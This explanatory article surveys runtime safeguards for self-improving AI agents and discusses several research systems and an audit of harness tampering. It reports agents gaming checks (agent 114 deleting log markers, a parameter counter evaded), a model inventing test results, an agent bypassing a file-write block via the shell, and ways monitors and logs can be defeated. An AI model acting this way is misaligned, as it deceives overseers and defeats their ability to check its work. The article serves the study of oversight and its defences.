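# Runtime safeguards for self-improving AI agents: monitoring, kill switches, protected logs and limits on self-modification

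## What a self-improving agent is and what runtime safeguards have to protect

Runtime safeguards for self-improving AI agents are controls that operate while the agent is working. Some monitor the agent or record what it does, others check or limit the changes it makes to itself, and a kill switch stops it. They supplement the safety training and testing that a developer does before release. Those earlier measures provide less assurance when the agent can change itself, because the agent running in its third week may differ from the one that passed the tests.

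An AI agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a neural network, today usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and control flow. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a harness written at Amazon, describes the harness as the software that "turns a model's requests into effects" and feeds back the results. When a coding agent fixes a bug, for example, the model outputs a request for a file, and the harness reads the file and adds its contents to the model's next input. The model then outputs an edit and a request to run the tests, and the harness carries out both and returns the result. This continues until the model outputs that it has finished. Since the model can affect the world only through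 the harness, most runtime controls sit in the harness or around it.

### One cycle of self-improvement

Any agent adapts during a long task, since error messages and file contents pile up in the model's input. That material usually goes when the task ends. Self-improvement means a change that lasts. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, write an agent as a pair A = (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and Σ for the harness, which they call the scaffold and divide into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. In slightly simplified notation, one step of self-improvement is then

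A_next = U(A, E)

where E is a signal that the agent produces by running, such as test results, a critique of its own work or a proposed edit, and U is the rule that turns this signal into a lasting change. Each such change is a self-modification, whether or not it improves anything.

An invented example makes the steps concrete. A company runs a coding agent that fixes bugs in its billing software every night. After several failures the agent proposes a change: a new line in its own instructions, "reproduce the bug before editing any file". The harness applies the change to a copy of the agent. An evaluator, meaning the program, model or person that does the scoring, then tests the copy on fifty old bugs with known fixes. The copy solves 31, where the current version solved 27. Finally a gate, a check outside the agent, decides whether the change may persist. If the rule is "keep whatever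 scores higher", the copy becomes the agent, and the next proposal comes from it. (Four extra bugs out of fifty could easily be luck. The gate in this example would keep the change anyway.)

AI companies already give agents a good deal of the work of improving AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The estimates also varied widely by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Choosing what to try next is a separate skill, closer to the "propose"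 step of the cycle. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared the next steps its model Claude chose at difficult points in real research sessions with a human researcher's choices, and Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. None of these figures describes an agent rewriting itself unattended, but they suggest that people are doing a shrinking share of the steps at which someone might have noticed a bad change.

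### What an agent can change about itself

Changes to prompts and memory are the easiest to deal with because they are plain text, so a reviewer can compare versions and restore the old one. Undoing a change still takes more than deleting it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three widely used coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found that in all three, a note written to a memory file came back in the model's input at the next session. Deleting the file did not remove the note, because the session transcript already held a copy.

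A reviewer can also read the differences between versions of tools and code, but has to work out what the new program will do, and that program may be the part of the harness that writes the log or enforces a limit. Ren and colleagues consider the risks most severe where the agent can modify its own source code. A prompt injection (an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page or file the agent reads) normally misleads an agent once, but if the misled agent commits a change to its tools or memory, the attack can affect later sessions. Rolling back to an earlier version restores the agent, and perhaps its files, but cannot recall a message the agent has already sent.

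Changes to an agent's weights are the hardest to oversee, because each update shifts a very large number of parameters in ways nobody can read. An operator who kept the old weights can easily reload them, but it is hard to notice that something went wrong and to find out which update caused it. Ren and colleagues write that a bad prompt is easy to revert, while a regression absorbed into the weights is "notoriously difficult to trace". They add that training an agent's experience into its weights tends to favour average cases and lose the rare manoeuvres the agent used to recover from errors. Each weight update therefore invalidates any earlier safety testing. They advise keeping changes in the harness while feedback is noisy, and moving them into the weights only once the new behaviour has proved stable.

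### A control the agent can edit is only a request

Suppose the billing agent's instructions include the rule "never change the test suite". The agent can edit its instructions, so it can delete the rule. It can also leave the rule in place and ignore it, because nothing outside the model enforces it.

Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the agent's working folder. In a test by Li and colleagues, the model wrote a file outside the folder in all five runs by using the shell, the tool for running system commands. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had refused. There was no attacker; the model was completing its task. In their most permissive mode, all three agents in the study could also write to their own settings files, though the experiment did not test whether the products would then adopt the new settings. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research agent that rewrites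 its own code, removed the log entries that its developers used to check it.

So where a control sits matters more than how it is worded. The trust boundary separates what the agent can write to from what it cannot, and a safeguard counts as a control only if the agent cannot write to it. Computer security researchers reached this conclusion half a century ago, when the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) pointed out that a user who can write programs can try to alter the operating system that is supposed to restrain that user. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements for this mechanism.

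The monitor must be tamper-proof. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) notes that if anyone can alter the monitor, by program or by hand, nobody can guarantee its integrity. It must also always be invoked, so any program that runs with the checks suspended becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. Finally, it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works in every case.

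Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check off, including when it acted on a user's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times. Gemini CLI's file tool has much the same flaw as the Honeywell hardware, in that its check is sound but another route bypasses it.

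Li and colleagues applied the three requirements to current defences for agents. Rules in the prompt fail all three. A sandbox, which confines the whole agent to a restricted part of the machine, can meet all three, and so can some systems that check each tool call against a formal policy. They warn that placing a defence outside the model is necessary but not sufficient, both for the reason just seen and because a monitor that is itself a language model reads text that the agent wrote. Other designers separate agents from their safeguards in similar ways. In L3M, the agent never writes its own permissions or budget, only the harness writes its log, and whoever can author an effect may not also authorise it. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a paper on a self-improving research agent, likewise calls for containment "that does not rely on the model's cooperation".

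Putting a component beyond the boundary also prevents the agent from improving it, so a designer who put the whole harness there would have an ordinary agent again. Anderson's third requirement helps because a smaller protected part leaves more of the agent open to change.

### The five safeguards and how they depend on one another

A detector of abnormal behaviour compares the agent's current behaviour with a baseline, a record of its normal behaviour, and raises an alarm when the two differ enough. It is meant to catch gradual or unannounced change. For example, an agent might pass its tests and then, after about twenty self-modifications, start opening customer records it never needed before. The detector's usefulness depends on its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events it flags, because people stop reading alarms that are usually wrong.

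A kill switch halts the agent from outside. It should be out-of-band, meaning that it works through a channel the agent does not use and cannot reach, because it is meant for cases where the agent keeps running after an ordinary stop command. This can happen even when the agent is not resisting. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running.

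Protected logs guard against a false or incomplete record of what the agent did. They are usually meant to be tamper-evident, which means people can detect an alteration afterwards even if they could not prevent it. Ordinary transcripts fall well short of this. When Li and colleagues planted a forged entry in a saved session, all three products they tested loaded it on resuming as if the user had typed it, in all eight runs of each product.

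Limits on self-modification cap how often the agent may change itself, or how much it may change at once. These caps matter because a hundred changes may each pass the gate as harmless but be harmful together, and a hundred changes a day may be more than people can review.

Separate evaluation keeps the evaluator and its held-out data (test cases the agent never sees) on infrastructure that the agent cannot write to. It is meant to stop an agent from raising its score without improving, either by finding the answers or by altering the test. Ren and colleagues describe the evaluator in a self-improvement loop as an attack surface, and warn that an agent that both proposes and accepts its own changes ends up confirming itself.

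Deployment checklists for self-evolving agents include controls of this sort, but one control can depend on another. For example, the billing agent writes a new test-running tool that skips any test slower than a second. Its score goes up because many of the tests its fixes used to fail were slow. If the evaluator uses the agent's tool, the gate keeps the change, but an evaluator on another machine, with its own copy of the tests, would measure no gain and discard it.

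Even if the change gets through, a monitor could notice that the agent now runs 90 tests per fix instead of 400, provided the log records the right number. If the new tool also writes the log and still prints "400 tests run", the monitor can't detect the drop. If the log is written outside the trust boundary, the alarm goes off, but someone has to be available to use the kill switch unless the operator has already connected the alarm to it. The engineer then needs the log to find the last good version, which takes much less time if the agent could change itself only twice a night rather than two hundred times.

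The operator must also decide what happens when one of these parts breaks. A control that fails closed stops the agent or refuses the action whenever it cannot complete its check. Li and colleagues tested the model-based permission monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI with five kinds of failed reply, including empty, malformed and missing ones. Both monitors blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retrying.

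### Two threat models

A threat model defines what a control has to withstand. There are two threat models for self-improving agents, and a result under the first may not hold under the second.

In the first case, the agent drifts or games its score, and it can damage a safeguard even though no part of the system intends to deceive anyone or defeat the controls. A loop that keeps whatever scores higher will also keep shortcuts, and errors in memory or tools build on one another. The test-skipping tool is an example, and a deleted log entry might be another if deleting it happened to raise the score.

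Under the second, the agent works against its controls. It picks actions because they avoid the alarm, falsify the record or keep it running, whether training left it with goals of its own or an attacker has taken it over. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a reference monitor for agents, assumes that the agent may be fully adversarial and may try to mislead the monitor about an action's purpose. The design therefore treats the model, its tools and its memory as one untrusted unit and sends every outside effect through a few channels that the monitor controls. No effect becomes irreversible until the monitor releases it. This holds only if the agent has no other way to affect the outside world and the host machine and the monitor work correctly. It also doesn't guarantee that the monitor makes the right decisions about what to release. L3M's designers likewise assume that an attacker's text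 has fully captured the model, and they concede that such a model can still do damage within its permissions.

Anderson drew the same distinction in 1972. Commercial designers had assumed that violations would be accidental, so their controls contained accidents but failed against malicious users. Most of the evidence on safeguards for self-improving agents has a similar limit, since it comes from research prototypes whose agents were not trying to defeat the controls. A detector that catches drift reliably could do much worse against an agent that has learned what the detector measures. Even the reassuring result on permission monitors is limited in this way, because Li and colleagues sent the monitors broken replies and harmless actions but did not try to get a harmful action approved.

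## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that removed the log entries used to check it

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a well-documented case of a self-improving agent disabling a check on itself. Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI built it in 2025. It is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are not feasible for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test, in which the system changes itself and then measures how well the new version solves programming tasks. "Darwin" refers to the system's growing population of agents, from which it breeds new ones.

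### How the machine works

A run starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small harness written in Python. In the main experiment, the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. The harness started with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The model's weights never change, so the agent improves itself only by changing the harness.

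Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent. The system keeps every working agent in an archive, and any of them can be the parent unless it already has a perfect score. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents that the search has not used much. For example, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the parent. This makes the search less likely to get stuck. When Zhang and colleagues always chose the best agent instead, the final score was 39.7%, compared with 50.0% under the weighted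 rule.

Next, a second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written as a feature request. The parent then implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a new agent.

This step has a small leak, because the prompt for o1 includes the benchmark's private tests, which the agent cannot see while it works on a task. A proposal could therefore carry an answer into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorised answers. The gains also carried over to other tests. The best agent from the main run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a separate benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

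Finally, the new agent takes a test. The main benchmark was SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each new agent tried ten tasks, and if it could still edit code, it tried fifty more. The strongest agents then tried another 140. Any agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Only 51.3% of the new agents met this condition. The other self-modifications left an agent that could no longer do basic editing.

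After 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Most of the changes behind this gain were ones a human engineer might have tried, such as replacing part of a file instead of overwriting the whole file, or making several attempts at fixing a bug and picking the best.

The agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents, mainly for computational rather than safety reasons. Zhang and colleagues explain that evolving these parts too could have needed exponentially more computing, and they list it as future work.

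### The experiment on false claims of tool use

When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes stopped calling its tools and wrote out a tool call and a result as ordinary text. In one example, it reported that six tests for a web framework had passed in a total of 0.001 seconds and explained that this speed was to be expected, although no tests had run. According to Sakana AI's own account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, such fake logs then became part of the model's input, and the agent continued as though its code had passed.

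The researchers tried to get the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this problem itself. They replaced the coding score with a score for genuine tool use and ran the system for 150 iterations, with each agent attempting three SWE-bench tasks. An agent could earn up to two points per task. The first was for a log with no invented tool use. The second depended on whether the agent had used tools in all of its calls to the model, and counted only if the agent had earned the first. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

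To detect tool calls the model had made up, the researchers had the agent's harness write special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. A detector then searched the model's plain text for those markers. If it found one, the model must have been imitating a tool call, since only the harness was supposed to write them. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers and hid the detector's code from it during self-modification.

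One agent in the archive, number 96, scored 1.67, the score that two perfect tasks and one half-solved task would give. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls to make invented calls easier for the harness to detect. Later versions tried various remedies, including deleting an invented call from the model's text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a partial but real fix. Deleting the text keeps a false test report out of the model's later input, although it doesn't make the model run the tests.

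Agent number 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. Its code no longer wrote the markers that the detector looked for, so the detector reported no invented tool use whether or not there was any.

In the published code, the old harness wrote three marked entries for each tool call, giving the tool's name, its input and its result. The new one put the same information in a single structured record, and a code comment described this as using a structured format instead of text markers. A busy reviewer could easily have approved the change as a tidy-up. It broke an explicit instruction, but it's unclear from the code alone whether the model made the change to defeat the detector.

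The search could produce this behavior without such a motive, because removing the log entries that the detector checks raises the score. There is some evidence that the model's knowledge of the detector also mattered. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of gaming happened more often when they did not hide the checking functions, though they don't report by how much. Agent 114 gamed the check even though the functions were hidden.

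The detector was outside the agent's control, but it depended on markers written by code the agent could modify. The agent could therefore defeat the check without seeing or touching the detector. The obvious remedy is to have a program outside the agent run the tools and record each call. Tamper-evident cryptographic logs would not have solved this on their own, because the agent altered no existing entries and only changed what its code wrote from then on.

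The experiment was small, with three tasks per agent, and it used a model that is now well behind the best ones. A stronger model might invent tool results less often, but it might also find changes of this kind more quickly.

### What the sandbox and the change record did

The researchers ran every agent in a sandbox with a time limit, limited network access and no way to modify the host machine. The sandbox was meant to contain accidents. It did not stop the agent from removing the markers, because the agent did so only by editing its own code, which it was allowed to do.

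The archive kept each agent's code changes, scores and parent, and Sakana AI says this record made the removal of the markers easy to find. The record of code changes survived because the outer loop kept it where the agent couldn't reach it. The agent's own code wrote the tool log, which became useless as soon as the agent changed the format.

Someone still had to read the agent's changes to find the edit. A perfect score after two modifications is a good reason to look closely at an agent, but the same edit might well have gone unnoticed if it had been one of thirty in an agent with a middling score. Sakana AI also acknowledges that detecting the behaviour afterwards does not prevent it, and that prevention needs more work. Zhang and colleagues raise the option of including a part that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system, similar to the fixed kernel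 of the Infinity Machine.

### Hyperagents: the improvement procedure becomes editable

The successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine lets the agent edit more of the system. In the original, the agent couldn't edit the step in which o1 proposes changes, and the researchers had written the instructions for that step with coding in mind. That works when the task is coding, because an agent that gets better at fixing bugs should also get better at editing itself. Learning to judge research papers doesn't improve an agent's self-editing in the same way.

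*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent changes the program. Since the meta agent is part of the program, it can also rewrite itself. It starts each run with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

In one experiment the system worked on two tasks together for 100 iterations. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, and the other was to design the reward signal for training a simulated four-legged robot. The median test score rose from 0 to 0.710 on the first task and from 0.060 to 0.372 on the second. (Part of the first gain was trivial, because the starting agent scored zero only for giving its answers in the wrong format.)

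A transfer experiment tested whether the improvement procedure had got better. The researchers took programs from the earlier runs and gave them a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They froze the meta agent and gave it 50 iterations to produce a better grader. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of zero, while the evolved programs achieved 0.630. The gain was 0.620 when the researchers transferred only the evolved meta agent and 0.100 when they transferred only the evolved task agent. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from changes to the improvement procedure, so someone who had reviewed it only at the start of the run would have known little about the version in use at the end.

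The evolved programs also kept notes on which generation had performed best, why a recent change had gone wrong and what to try next. These notes seem to have helped the agents, but they are poor evidence for anyone checking the agents, for the same reason the tool log was.

The agent could not change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model, the number of iterations or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed for safety, to prevent the agent from gaming its evaluation and to keep runs comparable. In a side experiment, they let the agent rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The average score over the two tasks reached 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice throughout and 0.532 for the rule the researchers had written by hand. None of these differences was statistically significant, so at least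 in this test, preventing the agent from changing the rule did not measurably lower the score.

The researchers regard this boundary as temporary. They want future versions to modify the evaluation procedure, then the environment in which the agent runs, and eventually its hardware. They also warn that such systems "can potentially evolve far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret", and that sandboxes and controlled evaluations may become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable. For this study they logged and published every prompt, tool call, code change and result, which helps outsiders audit the runs but doesn't speed up the auditing.

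### Should the evaluator stay fixed?

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that fixed evaluation exposes both systems to worn-out benchmarks, biased judges and reward hacking (raising the score without doing what the score is meant to measure). It proposes letting evaluators evolve along with the agents. A new evaluator takes over only if it passes a check against known correct answers that do not depend on any evaluator. This design therefore still relies on a fixed check, although that check is smaller than a whole evaluation procedure.

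AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of a research agent, suggests that a fixed evaluator can work well if the agent never sees the scores that decide whether a rewrite is kept. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built it at the company Weco AI and describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). While the agent works on a task, it sees a public score. An outer loop then scores the agent's final answer on held-out data and keeps a rewrite only if the average of these private scores goes up. In an eight-day run, the loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

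The researchers then measured reward hacking on a kind of task they had not used to select agents. The agent had to write faster versions of small programs for graphics chips. It could see how fast each program ran in isolation, while the researchers checked how much of the speedup remained when they used the program to train a real model. The starting agent reward-hacked in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%, although nothing in the loop had directly rewarded this improvement. The rate for the company's human-designed agent was 39%.

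This result is more encouraging than agent 114's, perhaps because AIDE² took the winning score from data that the agent never saw, while the tool-use experiment took it from a log that the agent's own code wrote. But the sample is small (55% and 32% of 38 cases are about 21 and 12), it comes from a single line of agents, and Srikanth and colleagues cannot say which rewrites reduced the hacking.

In the same run, the final agent's code included a patch for a flaw in one task's held-out scoring script. The flaw made every test case crash whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation when it could have exploited it. The repair is still a little worrying as a matter of design, because if a change to the agent can alter how the held-out scoring behaves, a different change could presumably have altered it for the worse.

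### An audit of five systems

Agent 114 was one agent in one experiment. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) tried to find out how common such changes are. They define "harness tampering" as a self-modification that makes an agent look better without making it better, or that breaks a condition people's trust in the results depends on.

They classify each case in two ways, first by the role of the affected code. Execution code runs a version of the agent, evaluation code turns its output into scores, and selection code determines which versions to keep. Recording code saves versions and results, and propagation code passes memory or records to later iterations. Agent 114's change would fall under recording.

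The second classification is by which of seven obligations the change violates. The examples below are invented and use the billing agent from the previous section.

| Obligation | What must hold | How the billing agent could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion people draw from it | It counts a bug as fixed if the program starts without crashing |
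| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | The log shows 400 tests when only 90 ran |
| Procedural integrity | The change respects the agreed procedure | It tries each bug three times and reports the best try, though the rules allow one |
| Authorization and access | The agent stays within its permissions | It reads the file of known fixes |
| Protected artifacts and state | Protected files keep their contents | It rewrites a test that its fix fails |
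| Provenance | Each result belongs to the right version and source | It reports an older version's score as its own |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | It leaves out the slow tests |

To measure how well an auditor can spot tampering, the researchers needed examples with known answers, but real self-modifications aren't labelled. They took recorded changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, HyperAgents and AFlow, a system that searches for better agent workflows. They then used a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, to insert pairs of edits into these changes. In each pair, one edit violated an obligation, while the other was harmless but sat in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose. The pairing was meant to stop an auditor from doing well merely by recognising GPT 5.6 Sol's coding style.

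In the first task, auditors saw the whole change with one segment pointed out and had to decide whether that segment was tampering. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 49.6% for random guessing. In the second task, auditors had to find the tampering without help, which is closer to what a real reviewer does. GPT 5.6 Sol found the largest share of the planted edits, 86.7%, with a false-alarm rate of 9.3% on the harmless ones. Claude Opus 5 found 84.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 9.4%.

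Some models did much worse. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never raised a false alarm but found only 24.8% of the tampering. A small model the researchers trained for the job found 83.4% but also flagged 81.2% of the harmless edits, which makes it nearly useless by itself. Even the best auditors often failed to explain what they found. In the first task, Claude Opus 5 identified the correct role for 47.6% of the planted tampering and the correct obligation for 49.5%.

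GPT 5.6 Sol wrote the planted edits and then came first at finding them, which may be a weakness of this test. It had no such advantage in the first task, where it was slightly less accurate than Claude Opus 5 and the cheaper GPT 5.6 Luna.

Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the audit of real runs because of its price. It had found 74.9% of the planted tampering, with a false-alarm rate of 6.3%. They applied it to the published records of five systems: the three already mentioned, ADAS, in which a fixed agent designs new agents, and ScientistOne, an automated research system. ScientistOne's agents modify the workspace and shared settings in which they operate, but the system does not rewrite its own harness.

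| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings still present in the final best agent (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column gives the number of findings that each run's best agent inherited from its ancestors. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations were still there at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. This is to be expected, because these systems build each agent on an earlier one and the loop has no step that checks for such flaws. A flawed change to the logging code, for example, stays in every descendant until a later change happens to remove it.

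The kind of tampering also differed between systems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% of the findings concerned recording code, which is notable given what agent 114 did. In HyperAgents, 59% concerned evaluation, which is surprising because the agent can't reach the system's evaluator. This may be because the audit classifies code by what it does, regardless of where it is. HyperAgents' programs contain a lot of code that scores and judges things, because they track their own performance and one of their tasks is to judge papers.

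### How far to trust these rates

The audit reported tampering in most iterations of three well-known systems, but there are good reasons to be careful with this result.

The first is the auditor's false alarms. A rate of 6.3% sounds low, but it applies to each harmless edit, and one iteration can contain many. Suppose an iteration has ten harmless edits and no tampering, and that Luna flags each edit independently at this rate. The chance that it flags at least one is

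1 − (1 − 0.063)^10 ≈ 0.48

so about 48% of perfectly clean iterations would count as tampered. With three harmless edits the figure is 18%, about the same as the rate for AFlow, and with twenty it is 73%, about the same as the rate for HyperAgents.

The number of findings per iteration helps to test this explanation. For false alarms alone to produce AFlow's rate, each iteration would need about three harmless edits, which would produce about 0.20 findings per iteration. Luna reported 0.18, and the figures for ScientistOne fit about as well. All the findings for these two systems could therefore be false alarms, though this doesn't show that they were.

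Independent false alarms don't explain the results for ADAS and HyperAgents well. To reach 84.6% for ADAS by false alarms alone, each iteration would need about 29 harmless edits. That would give about 1.8 findings per iteration, but Luna reported only 1.12. The gap for HyperAgents is smaller, with about 1.3 findings expected and 0.94 reported. A repeated mistake might explain both results, for instance if Luna flagged the same harmless feature about once in every iteration.

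The rates could also be too low. Luna missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so it probably missed some real tampering as well. The harmless edits in the test were deliberate lookalikes, placed exactly where tampering would be. An ordinary edit, such as a better file viewer, should set off fewer false alarms, so the 48% false-alarm rate is probably too high for real changes. Wang and colleagues also inspected a sample of Luna's findings on real changes by hand, but the rates they report are Luna's own counts, not corrected for its errors.

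The word "tampering" can also mislead. Wang and colleagues define both of their classifications by the observable difference between the code before and after a change, regardless of what the model intended or whether the change helped the agent. A careless edit that drops a field from a results file can count as tampering, just like a deliberate attempt to hide a failure.

This probably helps explain why the audit flagged 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations, although Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents the machine produced. The two findings are compatible if most of the flagged changes were bugs, shortcuts or false alarms. But a bug in the code that records results can mislead an overseer as badly as deliberate deception would.

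The audit is better evidence that such changes occur, and can survive for a long time, than of how often they occur. It also indicates what regular auditing would cost. Luna's entire run on the second task cost $7.90 at list prices, compared with $22,000 for one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The human reading that follows is the expensive part. At a rate of 63.1%, people would have to look at almost two thirds of all iterations, so the auditor would save them little work. If they can't read everything, the earliest changes are probably the best place to start, because every later agent may inherit them.

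## The Infinity Machine: keeping the grader outside the part the agent can edit

Agent 114 could earn a perfect score because its own code wrote the log that the detector read. The Infinity Machine rules out this kind of failure by keeping every part of the grading where the agent cannot change it. Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, an independent researcher, built it for problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a smaller quantum circuit for a given job. *Infinity Machine* describes the system's work on fourteen problems over six days in October 2026, which cost about $180 in model usage. The system beat the best published results on four open problems in quantum information.

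### The kernel and the genome

The Infinity Machine has two parts, the genome and the kernel. The agent may change its genome, which holds its prompts, tools and skills, a playbook of lessons from earlier runs and, as in Hyperagents, the procedure it uses to improve itself. The kernel holds the programs that score solutions, the hidden test data, the archive of earlier versions, the spending limits and the policy on permitted changes. Ganesan's rule is to put whatever the agent may legitimately want to change in the genome and keep out anything that would let it change its own grade.

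Each agent works in a fresh sandbox that contains the genome and the public part of the task, but not the kernel's code, the hidden data or any passwords. The public part includes a program that the agent can use to check its own work. An agent that altered this program would gain nothing, because the kernel scores the finished solution in a separate sandbox with its own copy of the program.

The kernel also ignores the agent's report of what it ran, which can be false, like the invented test results in the tool-use experiment. It records the tool calls itself and scores the solution the agent leaves behind. Ganesan found the agents' notebooks useful, but nothing an agent writes in them can raise its score.

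While an agent works on a problem, it sees only a public score. If the task has hidden data, the score that counts is a private one, computed on data no agent sees. In one task, the agents redesigned part of a computer chip to use less energy. They could measure their designs on one simulated workload, and the kernel also measured them on another. The best design used 128.8 femtojoules per operation on the first and 130.1 on the second, so the agents had not simply tuned it to the workload they could see.

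Many of the mathematical problems have no hidden data, because a circuit either does its job or doesn't. For these problems, the kernel computes the private score by running the same checking program again. This protects against a false report from the agent but not a flaw in the checking program.

### How the gate decides

A separate loop changes the genome. A meta agent reads the records of recent runs, looks for a weakness and proposes one edit. It must state its evidence and predict which tasks the edit will improve. The kernel later compares these predictions with the results and picks a meta agent less often if its predictions keep failing.

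The kernel then puts the edited genome through a gate:

| What the gate checks | Rule |
|---|---|
| Files changed | At most 12, all of them in the genome |
| Kernel files | Identical byte for byte |
| Score on seen tasks | No drop of more than 0.03 |
| Score on held-out tasks | No drop of more than 0.03 |
| Cost | At most 1.5 times that of the current version |
| Unusually large gain | Above 0.3, a person must review the change before it takes effect |

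The file checks come first. A simple program compares the files without using a language model, so the meta agent can't affect the outcome with a persuasive explanation.

The candidate and the current version then attempt the same small programming tasks. The seen tasks are to write a program that reads spreadsheet files, to plan a short route between points on a map, and to colour a network so that neighbouring points have different colours. The held-out tasks are to merge overlapping intervals and to pack items into bins. They are meant to catch changes that help with the seen tasks but do harm elsewhere. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the gate allows a drop of up to 0.03.

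The cost limit is there because an agent can often score a little higher just by spending more. For example, making twice as many attempts and keeping the best can raise its score without improving its method.

### The only change that has reached the gate

So far the gate has evaluated one candidate. The system had drawn four lessons from its first 16 runs and added them to the playbook. One was to list the approaches earlier runs had tried and pick a new one. Another was to run a one-minute trial before starting a long computation.

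With these lessons, the agent scored 0.944 on the seen tasks, compared with 0.927 for the current version. Both versions scored 1.000 on the held-out tasks. Testing the new version cost $5.50, 2.02 times the $2.72 for the current one, so the gate rejected the change. Ganesan explains that the lessons made the agent run more experiments, which led to both the small gain and the extra cost.

Even the small gain of 0.017 may not be real, since the gate allows 0.03 for chance and each version attempted each task only once. The held-out tasks could not have shown an improvement because the current version already had a perfect score on them.

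The cost rule also has a gap because it compares each candidate only with the previous version. Two changes that each multiplied the cost by 1.42 would both pass, but together they would double it. The same four lessons might therefore have passed if the system had submitted them two at a time.

The Infinity Machine has therefore not yet shown that it improves itself. All its discoveries came from the original genome, as Ganesan acknowledges. Ganesan made the most helpful changes by hand. For example, after the first session on one quantum problem found nothing, Ganesan wrote new search strategies for mathematical tasks, and the next session set a record.

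The gate has had little testing. It worked as designed on a harmless change that cost too much, but nobody has reported how it handles a change that games the tests.

### Why a large gain is suspicious

Real improvements to an agent that already works tend to be small. In the main run of AIDE², Srikanth and colleagues found that the seven accepted rewrites raised the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778 over eight days, an average of about 0.011 each. A single gain of 0.3 would be four times the total gain from that run. The comparison is rough because the two systems use different tasks.

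A broken or leaky test can let an agent reach the top score in one step. Agent 114 needed only two modifications. In the Infinity Machine, one agent reported within two and a half minutes that it had cut a tiny neural network from five parameters to one, when it had only moved the other four to where the counter didn't include them.

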